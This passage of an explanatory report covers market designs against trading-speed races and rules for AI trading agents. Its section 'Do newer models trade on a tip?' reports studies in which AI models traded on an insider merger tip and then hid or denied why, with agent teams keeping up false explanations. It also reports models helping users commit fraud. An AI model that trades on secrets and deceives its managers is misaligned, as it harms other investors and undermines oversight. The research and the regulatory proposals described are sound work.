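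Taiwan's five-second interval was 50 times as long as the one Budish and colleagues suggested, so its drawbacks may be larger than those of more frequent auctions. In *Call auction frequency and market quality*, Twu and Wang (2018) found that the market worked better overall as four earlier changes cut the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014.

Small investors in Taiwan still use batch auctions when they buy less than one standard unit of shares. Taipei Times reported in May 2026 that the exchange was considering shortening the five-second cycle for these trades. Taiwan News describes a proposal to shorten it to one second.

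### Evidence from Europe, laboratories and simulations

Several European exchanges run short auctions alongside continuous trading. In *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, Zhang and Ibikunle (2021) found that auctions lasting less than a second were associated with smaller losses by market makers to better-informed traders. But these auctions grew after regulators restricted trading in dark pools, which made trading harder overall, and the auctions only partly offset that effect.

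European auctions are also a weak test of whether batching could replace continuous markets. Aldridge cites a 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority in which 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their price from another market. Such an auction can protect its users from a speed race, but it needs a continuous market elsewhere to discover the price.

Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) found that batch auctions had lower trading costs than continuous trading in laboratory markets. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations by Wah and Wellman in which auctions also outperformed continuous trading, because they stopped races and matched buyers and sellers better by gathering them together.

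In Aldridge's own simulation, however, an ordinary exchange gave traders 52% more total benefit than batch auctions, partly because auctions made even the most impatient traders wait. The simulation compares what traders can see and how each market queues their orders, and its result does not cancel out the savings from ending races. Aldridge presents the result as refining the case for auctions, not rejecting it.

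### Delay, other markets and the last moment

An auction every 100 milliseconds makes an order wait 50 milliseconds on average. A person would not notice the delay, but prices remain out of date between auctions. Adadurov and colleagues cite research that puts the best interval for a typical S&P 500 share at a few seconds. Aldridge cites a model by Du and Zhu in which auctions can follow the same schedule as scheduled news, but should be much more frequent than news that comes at random.

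Waiting can be riskier when other markets keep trading. Suppose a market maker offers shares in an auction and wants to protect itself by buying a future in Chicago. The future trades continuously, so its price may rise before the market maker learns whether the auction has filled its order. Even if all the connected markets held their auctions at the same moment, traders would have to place one order without knowing the result of the other. Budish describes a possible solution, in which traders submit a single order for a combination of assets.

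Traders also have a reason to wait until the last moment, because later orders can use later news. If the exchange published likely auction prices during the interval, a trader could post a large false order early and cancel it just before the deadline. Hiding orders until the auction removes most of the benefit of doing this. Traders can still bid late, but waiting for the last 50 microseconds of news gives them an advantage only in the rare cases when something happens in that time.

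### Why exchanges keep selling speed

Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim asked why no US exchange had switched to batch auctions if investors would benefit. According to Budish, competition has cut US exchanges' average trading fee to about $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade, but the exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and data. Batch auctions would make those products much less valuable.

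In one model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would win customers and make money. But its competitors could copy it, and competition would then push trading fees back down, leaving nobody earning much from speed. Suppose three exchanges each make $300 million a year from selling speed. If one switches, it makes $500 million in the first year, then almost nothing once the others follow. Each exchange would therefore do better to keep the current design.

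In the model, regulators may not have to make every exchange switch. They might only need to give one exchange a large enough incentive, because traders would move to it and its competitors would have to respond. This depends on US rules that let the same share trade on any exchange and help orders move easily between exchanges. An exchange with little competition, like Taiwan's, faces different incentives. Indriawan and colleagues point out that even there, continuous trading brought more volume, which usually means more revenue.

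Budish also explains that political pressure for change is weak because the races cost each investor very little. The few firms that earn a great deal from them have a strong reason to defend them.

### Speed bumps for everyone

IEX, a US exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Because the delay is equal, it does not change who wins when one trader tries to withdraw an ordinary posted price before a rival trades at it. A withdrawal that would have arrived 10 microseconds after the rival's order without the delay still arrives 10 microseconds after it.

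The delay helps when the exchange adjusts an investor's price automatically, as it does for an order to buy at the midpoint between the best prices nationwide. If the midpoint falls and a fast trader tries to sell at the old price, IEX's computer receives the new prices and updates the investor's order while the trader's order is still waiting. So the delay only needs to be slightly longer than the time the exchange takes to update its prices.

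A speed bump of this length does not slow an AI agent that needs a second to read an announcement. It also leaves market makers to protect their own fixed-price quotes, and most of the races that researchers measured in London were over such quotes.

### Speed bumps for some traders

Other speed bumps, like Polymarket's, delay only orders that would trade immediately against a posted price. Market makers can therefore withdraw a stale quote before a rival trades against it, unless the rival's lead is longer than the delay. With a three-millisecond delay, for example, a market maker that sees news one millisecond after its fastest rival still has two milliseconds to withdraw its quote.

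The main complaint about speed bumps is that market makers can also use them against ordinary investors. Suppose an investor wants to buy 1,000 shares, half on one exchange and half on another that has a speed bump. After the first 500 shares trade, a market maker on the second exchange sees that somebody is buying and withdraws its offer while the speed bump delays the rest of the order. The investor gets only 500 shares at the displayed price.

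Evidence from Canada on delaying orders is mixed. In 2015, the TSX Alpha exchange began imposing a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that would trade immediately. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that the delay worsened trading conditions across the Canadian market, while a Bank of Canada paper found no effect on overall trading costs. In February 2020, the SEC rejected a similar four-millisecond delay proposed by Cboe, a US exchange operator, because Cboe had not shown that the delay would be fair to traders.

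A delay on one exchange can also move the problem to another. Adadurov and colleagues cite a model by Brolley and Cimon in which better-informed traders gather on the exchange without a speed bump. Market makers there would then lose more often and have to charge wider spreads, so the savings on one exchange could overstate the benefit to investors as a whole.

### Who decides the order on a blockchain?

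Blockchains also group transactions, into blocks, but they are not batch auctions, because the transactions in a block usually take effect one after another, at prices that change as each goes through. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, specialists called block builders choose which transactions to include and in what order. A bot that sees a large purchase waiting can buy just before it, which raises the price the customer pays, and sell just after.

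Maximal extractable value is the profit available from controlling the order of transactions. Adadurov and colleagues cite an estimate of $540 million over 32 months on Ethereum, about half of it from price differences between trading venues.

Stale prices are a particular problem for automated pools, programs that hold two currencies and exchange them at a price set by a formula. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, and trades on Ethereum execute only when a block is produced, about every 12 seconds. In a batch auction, a market maker can withdraw a stale offer before the deadline, but a pool has to accept any trade that fits its formula.

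Adadurov and colleagues estimated the value of faster updates by comparing four pools with prices on Binance, a large crypto exchange, between June and August 2026. A pool that updated every second instead of every 12 would be exposed to an average price change 84.5% smaller. To offer as narrow a spread as one that updates every second, a market maker that updates every 12 seconds would have to turn away at least 84.5% of trades from people who know the new price. But faster updates may also attract more of these people. In simulations that the paper cites, moving to one-second updates raised the number of trades exploiting the gap between old and new prices by 535%.

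### Selling the head start

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and later records them on Ethereum. A single computer, the sequencer, orders transactions by when they arrive. They take unpredictable routes to the sequencer, so traders often send many copies of the same transaction, hoping that one arrives first. Traders pay fees on the failed copies, which also take up space that others could use.

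Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this race. Suppose *N* equally placed traders want the same opportunity, which is worth *V* after the fee for a successful trade, and each copy costs *C*. In equilibrium, they send a total of

(*N* − 1) / *N* × *V* / *C* copies.

If four traders compete for $100 and each copy costs a $1 fee, together they send 75 copies and keep $25 between them. With ten traders, total fees rise to $90. As with faster connections to exchanges, any trader who cuts back alone loses more races.

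On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which sells priority. Every minute, traders submit hidden bids for the next minute's "express lane". The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For that minute, everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds, so the winner can beat a rival who was up to 200 milliseconds faster. The money goes to the treasury of the organisation that governs Arbitrum, and winners may resell their access.

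In the model, traders who lose the auction send fewer copies because they are less likely to win the race. The winner sends more than they do, but the total still falls. Traders spend less on racing and more on bids, and the platform earns more overall.

Capponi and Zhu then compared Arbitrum with four other blockchains from two months before the launch to two months after. They counted identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other as repeats. Repeats fell significantly on Arbitrum relative to the other networks, while revenue from auctions and failed repeats rose. A separate comparison within Arbitrum, adjusted for trading volume and fees, implies about 36% to 44% fewer repeats, but this estimate is less reliable because other changes on Arbitrum could have affected it.

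Timeboost did not end the race or spread its profits widely. Capponi and Zhu cite a study by Messias and Ferreira Torres, which found that a few users dominated the express lane and many transactions still failed. Both studies can be right, because spam can fall and still be common. Capponi and Zhu also found that traders without priority failed more often when they competed for an opportunity. In their model, selling priority to several winners could further reduce wasteful copies if many traders take part.

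The sale turns some spending on speed into income for the platform, but it does not give people equal access to information. The platform creates the 200-millisecond delay and sells an exemption from it. Even with the delay, a trader who reads news two seconds sooner can act 1.8 seconds before a slower reader who has bought the exemption.

### Fair ordering and hidden transactions

Order-fairness protocols try to prevent one computer from choosing the order of transactions to suit itself. Several computers record when each transaction arrives, and one transaction goes before another if most of the computers received it first. This still rewards anyone who can reach most of the computers first. The majorities can also conflict. Suppose three computers receive transactions in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two received A before B, two received B before C, and two received C before A, so no order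 satisfies every majority. The protocol then has to treat the three transactions as a tie or use another rule.

Other proposals ignore arrival times. Capponi and Zhu mention one by McLaughlin and colleagues that orders transactions to keep prices as stable as possible.

Hiding a transaction until its place in the order is fixed stops a bot from copying it or buying ahead of it, because the bot can't see other people's trading plans early. It does not stop races over public news, because a bot that sees a price change on another exchange can still send its own hidden transaction.

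### Discounting bids for better timing

Alqithami (2026), in *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks*, proposes an auction that neither delays messages nor sells priority. It reduces each bid according to how much time the bidder had to spare before the deadline. The amount that counts is

*b* × e^(−*λt*),

where *b* is the bid, *t* is the spare time and *λ* sets how steep the discount is.

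Suppose a nearby bidder offers $100 and has 40 milliseconds to spare, while a distant bidder offers $99 and has none. If *λ* is 0.001 per millisecond, the nearby bid counts as $96.08, so the distant bidder wins and pays $96.08, the lowest bid that would have won. If the delays are fixed and measured correctly, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. In this example, the item goes to the bidder who values it $1 less, and a steeper discount can make that loss larger.

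Alqithami designed the auction for selling single items, such as time on a satellite link, and tested it in simulations. In networks modelled on Starlink satellites and the internet, the winners' value averaged 99.6% to 99.7% of the best possible, and the measured benefit of being closer fell to zero. Small auctions between spacecraft did worse because the delays varied much more. Errors of up to 10 milliseconds in measuring delays made little difference.

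To adjust for differences in connection speed, an exchange would need trustworthy measurements of every trader's delay, and traders would have a reason to make their connections look slower. Adjusting for reading speed would be even harder, because an exchange can measure how long a signal takes to travel but cannot tell whether an agent spent two seconds reading an announcement or waiting to send its order.

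### What each design removes and who pays

The designs differ in which head starts they reduce and where the money goes.

| Design | Head starts it reduces | Who pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions every 0.1 seconds | Faster action, and faster delivery when the lead is well under 0.1 seconds | Fast traders lose profits, exchanges lose speed fees and everyone waits | Investors, if spreads narrow |
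| Equal delay, as on IEX | Faster delivery of other exchanges' prices, for orders that IEX reprices | Fast traders lose profits and everyone waits briefly | Investors whose orders IEX reprices |
| Delay only for trades against posted prices | Faster delivery and action, up to the length of the delay | Traders who accept posted prices | Market makers, and investors if spreads narrow |
| Timeboost | None; it sells a lead of up to 200 milliseconds in faster action | The winning bidder pays money and everyone else waits | Arbitrum's treasury |
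| Order-fairness protocols | None directly; they stop one computer from choosing the order | Users may wait longer | Users whom bots would have traded ahead of |
| Hidden transactions | Early access to other people's trading plans | Users may wait longer | Users whom bots would have traded ahead of |
| Timing discount | Faster delivery and action due to location | Nearby bidders, who have to bid more to win | The seller receives the winner's payment |

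Faster reading is not in the table because all these designs take effect when an order arrives, after the reading is done. Only a long wait between publication and trading would reduce the advantage of reading faster.

Batch auctions would do the most to end traders' wasteful races to be microseconds faster, but exchanges would lose income by introducing them. Arbitrum, by contrast, earned more from selling traders a head start through Timeboost than it had from the race.

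## What rules could keep AI agents' use of information fair?

Rules can do the most about early access. Publishers can keep documents hidden until the release time, and regulators can hold a firm responsible when its agent trades on a secret. Faster reading is much harder to regulate without discouraging useful analysis. EU and British rules on automated trading already cover many agents at professional firms, but no regulator had written rules for the agents that brokers connected to customers' accounts in early 2026.

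| Proposal | Who would act | Head start it reduces | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free machine-readable release | Companies and public bodies | Faster delivery, and faster reading of figures | Putting the bad news in prose |
| Hiding files until release | Companies and public bodies | Early access | Getting the address or file from an insider |
| Pause in trading after news | Exchanges | Faster delivery, reading and action | Trading something related |
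| Testing, records and named responsibility | Trading firms | None directly, but records help to expose early access | Having a person place the orders |
| Training agents on the rule book | Trading firms and AI companies | Early access | Retraining the agent or telling it to put profit first |
| Limits on using customers' data | AI companies | Early access | Selling the information instead of trading on it |
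| Equal timing for customers | AI companies | Faster delivery | Selling faster processing |

### Publishing for machines and people

When a company publishes its results as an ordinary document, every reader's software first has to find the profit figure. A trading firm's specialised program might do this in five milliseconds, while a small investor's AI agent takes two seconds. If the company also released a free file with the figure labelled, both the firm and the investor could use simple code to read it in milliseconds.

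US companies already have to label the figures in the financial statements in their quarterly and annual SEC reports. But many announce their results in a press release first, and the labelled figures may not arrive until days later. Labelling the press release too would narrow the gap between good and basic software, but it would not help someone reading on a phone. It would also do little for news written in prose. For example, a company could label a record profit but mention the loss of its largest customer only in a footnote.

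Keeping a document secret until its release is easier. The program that opened the OBR's Budget forecast early only had to guess an address that followed a pattern. An address ending in 20 random letters and digits has about 10^31 possible forms, so even a program making a million guesses a second would have practically no chance of finding it. A random address does not protect the document if somebody leaks the link or the website lists it by mistake. A publisher can avoid those risks by blocking all access until the release time, as the timed release on GOV.UK is meant to do.

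A pause in trading is the only one of these proposals that would do much to reduce the advantage of reading faster. The Australian exchange ASX has long paused trading in a share for about ten minutes after an announcement likely to move its price, and US exchanges can halt trading in a share while its company releases important news. If trading restarts with an auction, an agent that read the announcement in two seconds has to compete with everyone who finished within ten minutes. A person who reads 240 words a minute can read 2,400 words in that time, which is enough for most press releases but only about a third of an average earnings call.

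While trading in a company's shares is paused, a fast reader can still trade shares in a competitor or a supplier. Pauses are also impractical for news that affects many markets at once. To stop trading on an inflation report, regulators in many countries would have to halt shares, bonds and futures together, and currencies have no central exchange to close.

### Which trading rules already cover AI agents?

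In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing on how existing, binding rules on automated trading apply to firms that use AI. These rules cover any trading in which software determines part of an order, such as its price, size or timing, even if a person approves the order before it goes out.

The rules do not cover software that only tells a trader about an opportunity, as long as the trader then places the order without an algorithm. They therefore do not apply to an agent that reports "this share looks cheap" if a person decides how much to buy and at what price. If the agent recommends buying 5,000 shares at $20 and a clerk enters that order, the rules probably do apply, because software chose the terms.

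Firms must test their algorithms before using them and again after any important change. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a model, switch supplier or replace a data feed. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an important change that nobody has tested. Firms must record and approve each important change, so an investigator can later find out which version was running.

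A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules. It must be able to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent, and ESMA expects it to explain how AI affects its trading decisions. Explaining this could be difficult for a firm that rents a language model and cannot inspect how it works. The EU's AI Act adds few duties for AI trading because it does not currently class it as high-risk.

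Tests also need to include news that may be false. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and, in some cases, an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. All three models sold the whole holding when they saw the report. A limit on position size would not have stopped them, because selling made the position smaller.

In August 2025, Britain's FCA published a review of trading firms' controls over their algorithms. The FCA added no rules but told firms to expect continued scrutiny, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. In July 2026, the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*. Britain will keep its existing system for holding named senior managers responsible, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the system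 applies to autonomous AI. The FCA also planned to review, within three to six months, which activities it regulates. The Mills Review does not cover trading between professionals, which the FCA is studying separately, according to International Adviser's *FCA's Sheldon Mills to lead review*.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers that provide access to an exchange to check orders against preset limits before they reach the market. Wang and Saxena propose that regulators require the same checks from anyone who deploys a trading agent, along with reports when something goes wrong. These reports could reveal a fault that several firms share because they use the same model, though a firm might still hide an incident that made money.

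Small investors' agents are harder to fit into these rules. At least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live customer accounts in the first half of 2026, Chmiel (2026) reports in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. The broker eToro, for example, lets customers' agents trade in separate accounts with fixed budgets. A budget limits the customer's losses but does not show where the agent got its information. In the United States, it is also unsettled whether a company that enables such trading counts as a broker, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). If it does not, it may have none of a broker's duties.

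### Whose knowledge counts when an agent trades?

Suppose a fund's agent searches the fund's shared files and finds a confidential memo about a takeover. It also reads several favourable public articles about the target company, and two hours later it buys its shares. Nobody told the agent to use the memo, and nobody checked its reasons for buying.

US insider-trading law requires a breach of duty, intent to deceive, and a trade made "on the basis of" the secret information. Courts disagree about what this phrase means, according to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* by Skadden lawyers Michael, Griswold and colleagues (2026). Some require proof that the trader used the information, while others require only that the trader knowingly possessed it. The SEC prefers the second standard, but it must still identify a person who knowingly possessed the information.

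Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look for that knowledge in the people around the model rather than in the model. An employee who knowingly gave the agent access to the memo might have had the required intent, and so might a manager who deliberately avoided finding out what the agent could read. Courts can sometimes treat what such employees knew as the firm's own knowledge. As of July 2026, there was no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model, so no court had tested this approach.

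Criminal cases are harder still because a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. An AI system has no intent in the usual legal sense. If the memo was in the shared folder by accident and nobody knew, there may be no guilty person.

Another US rule partly fills this gap by requiring brokers and investment advisers to have reasonable policies to prevent the misuse of secret information. The SEC can act against a firm with poor controls even if nobody trades. This puts the focus on whether the firm should have kept the memo out of the agent's reach, rather than on what anybody intended. Michael and colleagues suggest separating files by client and project, limiting which models can open them, and keeping records that compliance staff can check.

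Commentators disagree about whether these duties are enough. In *Artificial Insider*, Manabat (2026) argues that they only partly cover the risks of AI, and that financial firms should adopt insider-trading policies written specifically for it. When Manabat wrote, neither Congress nor the SEC had made a rule on insider trading by AI. Michael and colleagues emphasise that the existing standard requires reasonable controls, not perfect ones. Skadden advises financial firms, which benefit from that reading, but a flexible standard also makes sense while the industry is still working out which controls are effective.

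EU law presumes that a person who had inside information and traded did so because of it. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* that whoever uses an AI system should count as knowing any inside information the system takes in, so the presumption would apply to that user. They consider the presumption almost impossible to rebut when an AI makes the decision, because nobody can reconstruct its reasoning.

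One proposal would give a defence to users who built effective safeguards into their systems, such as access controls and continuous monitoring. EU law already gives companies a similar defence when an employee trades on information that the company had tried to keep from them. But a firm could write an impressive policy and ignore it, so a court would need evidence that the safeguards actually blocked access to restricted files.

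Records could also make the agent's decision easier to investigate. An investigator could run the same agent 100 times with the memo and 100 times without it. If it bought the shares 80 times with the memo and 20 times without, the memo clearly affected its decisions, whatever reasons it gave. Investigators can't rerun a human trader's decision this way. The method works only if the firm has kept the agent's instructions and data and the AI company still offers the same version of the model.

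### Do newer models trade on a tip?

Fortune (2023) described a simulation by the research group Apollo in which an AI model traded on a merger tip despite a warning that its managers would disapprove. The model then hid why it had traded.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario with seven openly available models, comparing single agents with teams of three. In each team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade and the third decided. The agents had no instructions to use the tip or hide it. Single agents traded on it in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. Teams also kept up a false explanation under questioning in 62.2% of all runs, and single agents in 31.0%.

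These rates are averages across several kinds of instructions, including some to pursue profit ruthlessly, so they do not predict how often a firm's agents would break the law. The models were also older and weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. The comparison does show that a firm still needs to keep secrets away from its agents when it splits a job among several of them, because the first agent can pass the tip to the others.

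Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, reduced the share of runs in which teams traded on the tip from 68% to 37%. Onyame and colleagues then used small models trained for honesty to guide larger ones. When the agents had ethical instructions but their firm's survival was at stake, this cut persistent lying by teams from 80% of runs to 3%.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, questions what such scenarios reveal about a model's own aims, since the prompt supplies the role, the pressure and the opportunity. Shkolnikov gave two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a history in which they had already traded on a tip, and measured how strongly they favoured denying it. The preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip.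 The size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording.

Explicitly telling the models to conceal the tip also raised their preference for denial, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with giving them only a motive. Investigators therefore have good reason to read the instructions a firm gave its agent, because part of the intent may be written there. The experiment did not test whether the models would choose to make the trade.

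*ReguSim* (2026) measured how often a simulated market rejected leading models' orders for breaking its rules. The average rejection rate was 8.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% for Claude Fable and 18.9% for Kimi K3. Astra submitted no orders in 42.5% of cases, compared with 10.7% for Claude Fable, so its lower rejection rate does not necessarily mean that it understood the rules better. Rejections were more common when the models had an aggressive trading style. Astra's rate was 3.2% with a conservative style and 14.6% with an aggressive one.

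Anthropic reported in summer 2026 that, in simulations, leading models had helped users commit fraud and coached people to disclose confidential information. These were selected failures, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Apollo's scenario has been public since 2023, so a newer model that refuses to act on the tip may have learned about the test in training. New, unpublished scenarios are therefore more informative.

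### Training agents on the regulator's rules

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) suggested training trading models to follow the regulator's rule book. The idea came from Anthropic's work on training a model to follow a written "constitution". Regulators or exchanges could require a trading model's constitution to include their rules. The firm would have to update the training whenever the model turned out to behave in ways the regulator did not intend, and keep reinforcing the rules so the model did not forget them.

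Hall, of the Bank of England, was unsure whether regulators needed to make this compulsory, because human managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do. He also expected each firm to need its own version. Regulators have so far relied mainly on managers' responsibility for their algorithms.

There is some evidence that agents can follow a simple rule. In Wang's tests, one instruction about holding cash cut the share of an agent's money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the instruction worked in all six comparisons. But a rule about cash is much clearer than one about insider trading, which may require an agent to judge whether a fact is important and whether the person who shared it broke a promise.

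Hall also wanted firms to test whether a model complied only to avoid getting caught. A firm could give its agent the same tip twice, once with a high chance of detection and once with a low one. If the agent refuses to use the tip only when detection is likely, it has learned to avoid punishment. Onyame and colleagues included both conditions in their experiment, so the test is practical.

The owner of a well-trained agent could retrain it or tell it to put profit first. Even an agent that followed every rule could profit from reading faster, because the rules allow it. EU law specifically protects research based on public data, even when collecting and analysing the data is expensive. Hall mentions a less risky approach that some firms already use, in which AI looks for trading ideas and simpler, more predictable code carries them out.

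### What may an AI company do with its customers' secrets?

A lawyer might ask an AI assistant to check a merger agreement a week before the merger is announced. If the AI company has promised to keep the document confidential, one of its employees who reads it and buys shares in the target could be liable under the US misappropriation theory, much like the lawyer in *O'Hagan*. In the EU, the ban on insider dealing covers anyone who has inside information, including an AI company.

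The law is less clear about patterns across many conversations, such as a sudden rise in questions about one carmaker's faulty part. The AI company's right to trade on such a pattern could depend on what it promised its users. A simple rule would forbid the company to trade on anything it learns from users' conversations, including totals and trends. The rule would also have to forbid selling those trends to a hedge fund, which could then trade on them before other investors.

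In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer in a case about prediction-market bets, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. The engineer had allegedly used internal tools to see the company's confidential list of popular searches. In a prediction market, information about what people search for can be worth money even if it is irrelevant to a company's shares.

Semafor reported that OpenAI banned employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets and dismissed one who did. But when Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including law firms and banks, it found that few had explicit rules about these markets. A ban on employees' bets also doesn't settle whether the company itself may trade.

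Banks manage a similar conflict by separating staff who advise on mergers from those who trade. An AI company that also managed investments could do the same by storing customers' conversations where its traders and their agents cannot reach them. US law requires brokers and investment advisers to have policies against misusing secret information, but this duty does not cover an AI company that is neither. Congress could extend it to companies that handle large amounts of confidential business information. Outside auditors would then need to check who had opened the data, since customers cannot see this.

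Requiring an AI service to send information to all its customers at the same time would not remove every speed advantage. Suppose an AI company reads inflation reports and deliberately sends alerts to its best-paying customers two seconds before the rest. It is selling faster delivery of its own analysis. Lawmakers could copy the US rule that bars exchanges from sending prices to subscribers of their direct feeds before sending them to the public feed. That would stop the deliberate delay, but the company could still sell access to faster computers, which could produce the same two-second lead. A rule that also equalised processing speed would slow every customer to the pace of the slowest service.

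According to Chmiel, the Mills Review warns that an AI company's assistant might appear to search the whole market while showing a narrower set of products shaped by commercial deals. Requiring companies to disclose these deals would help customers more than giving them faster answers.

### When rules do more harm than good

Many of these rules cost about the same to follow for a small firm as for a large one. If testing and record-keeping cost $500,000 a year, a $1 billion fund would spend 0.05% of its assets on them, while a $10 million fund would spend 5%. The smaller fund might give up on AI, which would leave its larger rivals with less competition. ESMA reduces this problem by letting firms with simpler algorithms do less testing.

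Strict rules can also discourage useful research that combines public facts with minor non-public ones. Such research is lawful, but Michael and colleagues note that reasonable people disagree about which facts are important enough to restrict. A firm that fears misjudging a fact's importance might keep its agents away from all non-public data, and prices would then take longer to reflect what careful research could have found.

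Trading can also move somewhere with fewer rules. About nine million adults in Britain already ask AI apps financial questions, according to Chmiel, and only around two in five correctly identify what protection they have. If new duties make brokers' agents slow or expensive, some customers will ask a general chatbot what to buy and place the order themselves. The regulator would then have fewer records, and those customers would have less protection.

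These objections apply much more strongly to some rules than to others. Locking a document until its release doesn't slow anyone's analysis, and keeping a copy of an agent's instructions costs little. But a ten-minute pause in trading delays people who need to sell for reasons unrelated to the news. The pause is easiest to justify for rare, important announcements about a single company, when many investors would otherwise trade before they could read the news.
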